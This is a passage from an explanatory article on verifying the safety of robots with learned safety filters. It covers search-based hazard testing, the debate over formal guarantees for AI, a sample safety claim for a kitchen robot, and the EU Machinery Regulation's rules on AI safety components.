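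One of these workplaces has the same problem as the kitchen robot when it picks up a pan. An arm slows down outside its cell to keep collision forces acceptable, but the speed limit doesn't account for the heavy workpiece it has just gripped. The reward-guided search found this flaw in 25 attempts on average, compared with 71 for a random search. The guided search missed a flaw in only one run, when it settled on a collision that scored well but stayed below the force limit and never found the more dangerous one nearby.

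Each attempt is a sequence of eight moves chosen from 36 possible movements. There are almost 3 trillion such sequences, and each search could try only 320. Huck and colleagues stress that their method cannot show that a workplace is safe. A person also has to judge whether each hazard it finds is realistic.

A more basic limit is that the search counts only contact above the force limits as failure, so it would miss a burn from a gentle touch with a hot pan. To find harms that are missing from the robot's predicate, the simulation has to include the relevant physics, such as heat and moving oil, and its score has to cover more than the predicate does. The virtual person also needs a wider range of behaviour, which in a kitchen includes running, grabbing the handle, reaching across the pan and standing up suddenly from behind the counter. The engineer can then repeat the worst cases with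 the dummy.

Simulation misses hazards because nobody can simulate every sequence. Formal analysis covers every sequence, but Huck and colleagues point out that it can still miss hazards because it requires simplifications.

### The dispute over proofs about the world

Researchers have argued about this second limitation on a much larger scale. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that AI systems with serious potential for harm should come with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee has three parts: a world model that describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check. The kitchen robot's filter has the same structure. Its motion model is the world model, its failure set is the specification,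 and its braking calculation is the verifier.

Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof concerns symbols, not the physical world. Applying the proof there requires knowing the starting conditions and describing the surroundings in enough detail, which is hard even for simple machines and much harder for people and other living things. He argues that engineers can at best get guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. Someone would also have to keep inspecting the hardware, since brakes that matched the model last year may have worn since.

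Supporters of the proposal can reply that its guarantee is explicitly relative to the world model, and that the model does not have to be exact. It can include a range of values, such as any braking between 1 and 2 m/s², and the proof then holds for all of them. Engineers design bridges this way, by calculating with loads above those they expect. The system can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simple fallback when they diverge, as Cao and Bansal's filter does in a limited way. A proof also covers every situation in the model, including ones no tester would think to try, whereas tests sample only a few.

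The guarantee needs a model that covers what really happens and still lets the system do its job. Writing one seems feasible for the kitchen robot's braking, because the model needs only a few numbers, which an engineer can measure and check again every month. Modeling the cook is much harder. If the model allows people to do anything, the robot has no safe set, and if it assumes they never run, it is wrong whenever a child is at home. Covering a wider range of conditions also restricts the system more. The rule for following distance, for example, required a gap of over 700 m in the worst road conditions.

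A better world model also doesn't help if the specification is wrong. Even with a perfect simulation of the kitchen, a "no contact" specification would still permit the seven splashes. Dickson's objection is therefore a good reason not to call a robot safe just because of a proof, but it isn't a reason to skip the proof. An engineer who has proved that the braking rule works can spend the testing budget on oil, hands and hidden people instead.

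### Writing out the claim

A useful claim states what the proof covers, the conditions under which it holds, and which harms it leaves out. For the kitchen robot on a dry floor, it could read as follows. The test result is invented:

| Part of the claim | Statement |
|---|---|
| Failure set | The pan or the robot touches a person while the robot is moving |
| Motion model | The base drives in a straight line on dry, level tiles and brakes at 2 m/s²; people move at up to 1.6 m/s |
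| Action limits | The base drives at up to 1 m/s, and the arm holds the pan still relative to the base |
| Timing | The brakes take effect within 0.1 s of a change in the scene, including the interval between two checks |
| Sensing error | The robot detects everyone within 3 m; each measured gap is right to within 10 cm, and no hand or foot extends more than 10 cm beyond the detected outline |
| Start states | The robot is at rest and nobody is touching it or the pan |
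| Intervention | The robot brakes fully when the measured gap falls to 1.51 m, and stays at rest until the gap is larger |
| Time horizon | One trip of up to two minutes, from lifting the pan to putting it down |
| Excluded harms | Burns from spilled oil, burns from touching the pan once the robot has stopped, slips and falls, and damage to property |
| Evidence | A proof for the model above; 3,000 staged passes without contact while moving, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.1% per pass |

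If tests support the sensing error for only 99.9% of readings, the claim has to give that figure, and the conclusion becomes a probability.

A sales brochure could call the same robot "provably safe". The proof would be correct, but a buyer couldn't tell from that phrase that it assumes a dry floor and people who don't run. The full claim excludes burns from spills, which the robot's hard braking can cause, so this robot should not carry an open pan of hot oil. The designer can add a lid, or replace full braking with a gentler stop and recalculate the distance, but either change requires revising the claim.

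Engineers can also use each row to decide what to monitor. Somebody has to measure the braking regularly, and the robot should not carry a hot pan if it detects a wet floor or its last sensor check failed.

### What EU law will require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive. According to guidance also titled *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, from the German accident insurers' association DGUV, manufacturers must apply the Directive until 19 January 2027 and the Regulation from the next day, with no transitional period in which they can choose between them.

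Before a machine goes on sale, its manufacturer must show that it meets the Regulation's health and safety requirements. For six categories, an outside body must carry out the assessment. According to a European Parliament summary, one of these is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". That description fits a filter that keeps learning after the sale, but it less clearly fits a network that stays fixed, so the manufacturer of a robot with a latent filter should determine early whether the category covers it. The maker of a home robot also needs to check whether the Regulation applies, because it excludes some household appliances.

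An amendment that changed the EU's rules for AI in machines came into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks. Until then, a vision system that detects people and stops a machine could have fallen under both the Machinery Regulation and the technical requirements of the AI Act. The European Commission must now adopt a further legal act by 2 August 2028 to move those requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

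A notice from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) lists what the new requirements must reflect, including risk management, data governance, technical documentation, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Monitoring and incident reporting matter most for the gap between the formal predicate and actual harm, because they would include injuries that the robot logged as successful interventions.

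EU countries may also allow real-world tests of such AI systems under a plan agreed with the authorities, according to the amendment's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the change, arguing that AI increasingly does the work of mechanical safeguards and that workers can be seriously injured or killed when it fails. EUROGIP describes the aim as reorganising the obligations, not removing them, but adds that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. In the meantime, the general health and safety requirements apply in full. Until harmonised standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply with the requirements those standards cover.
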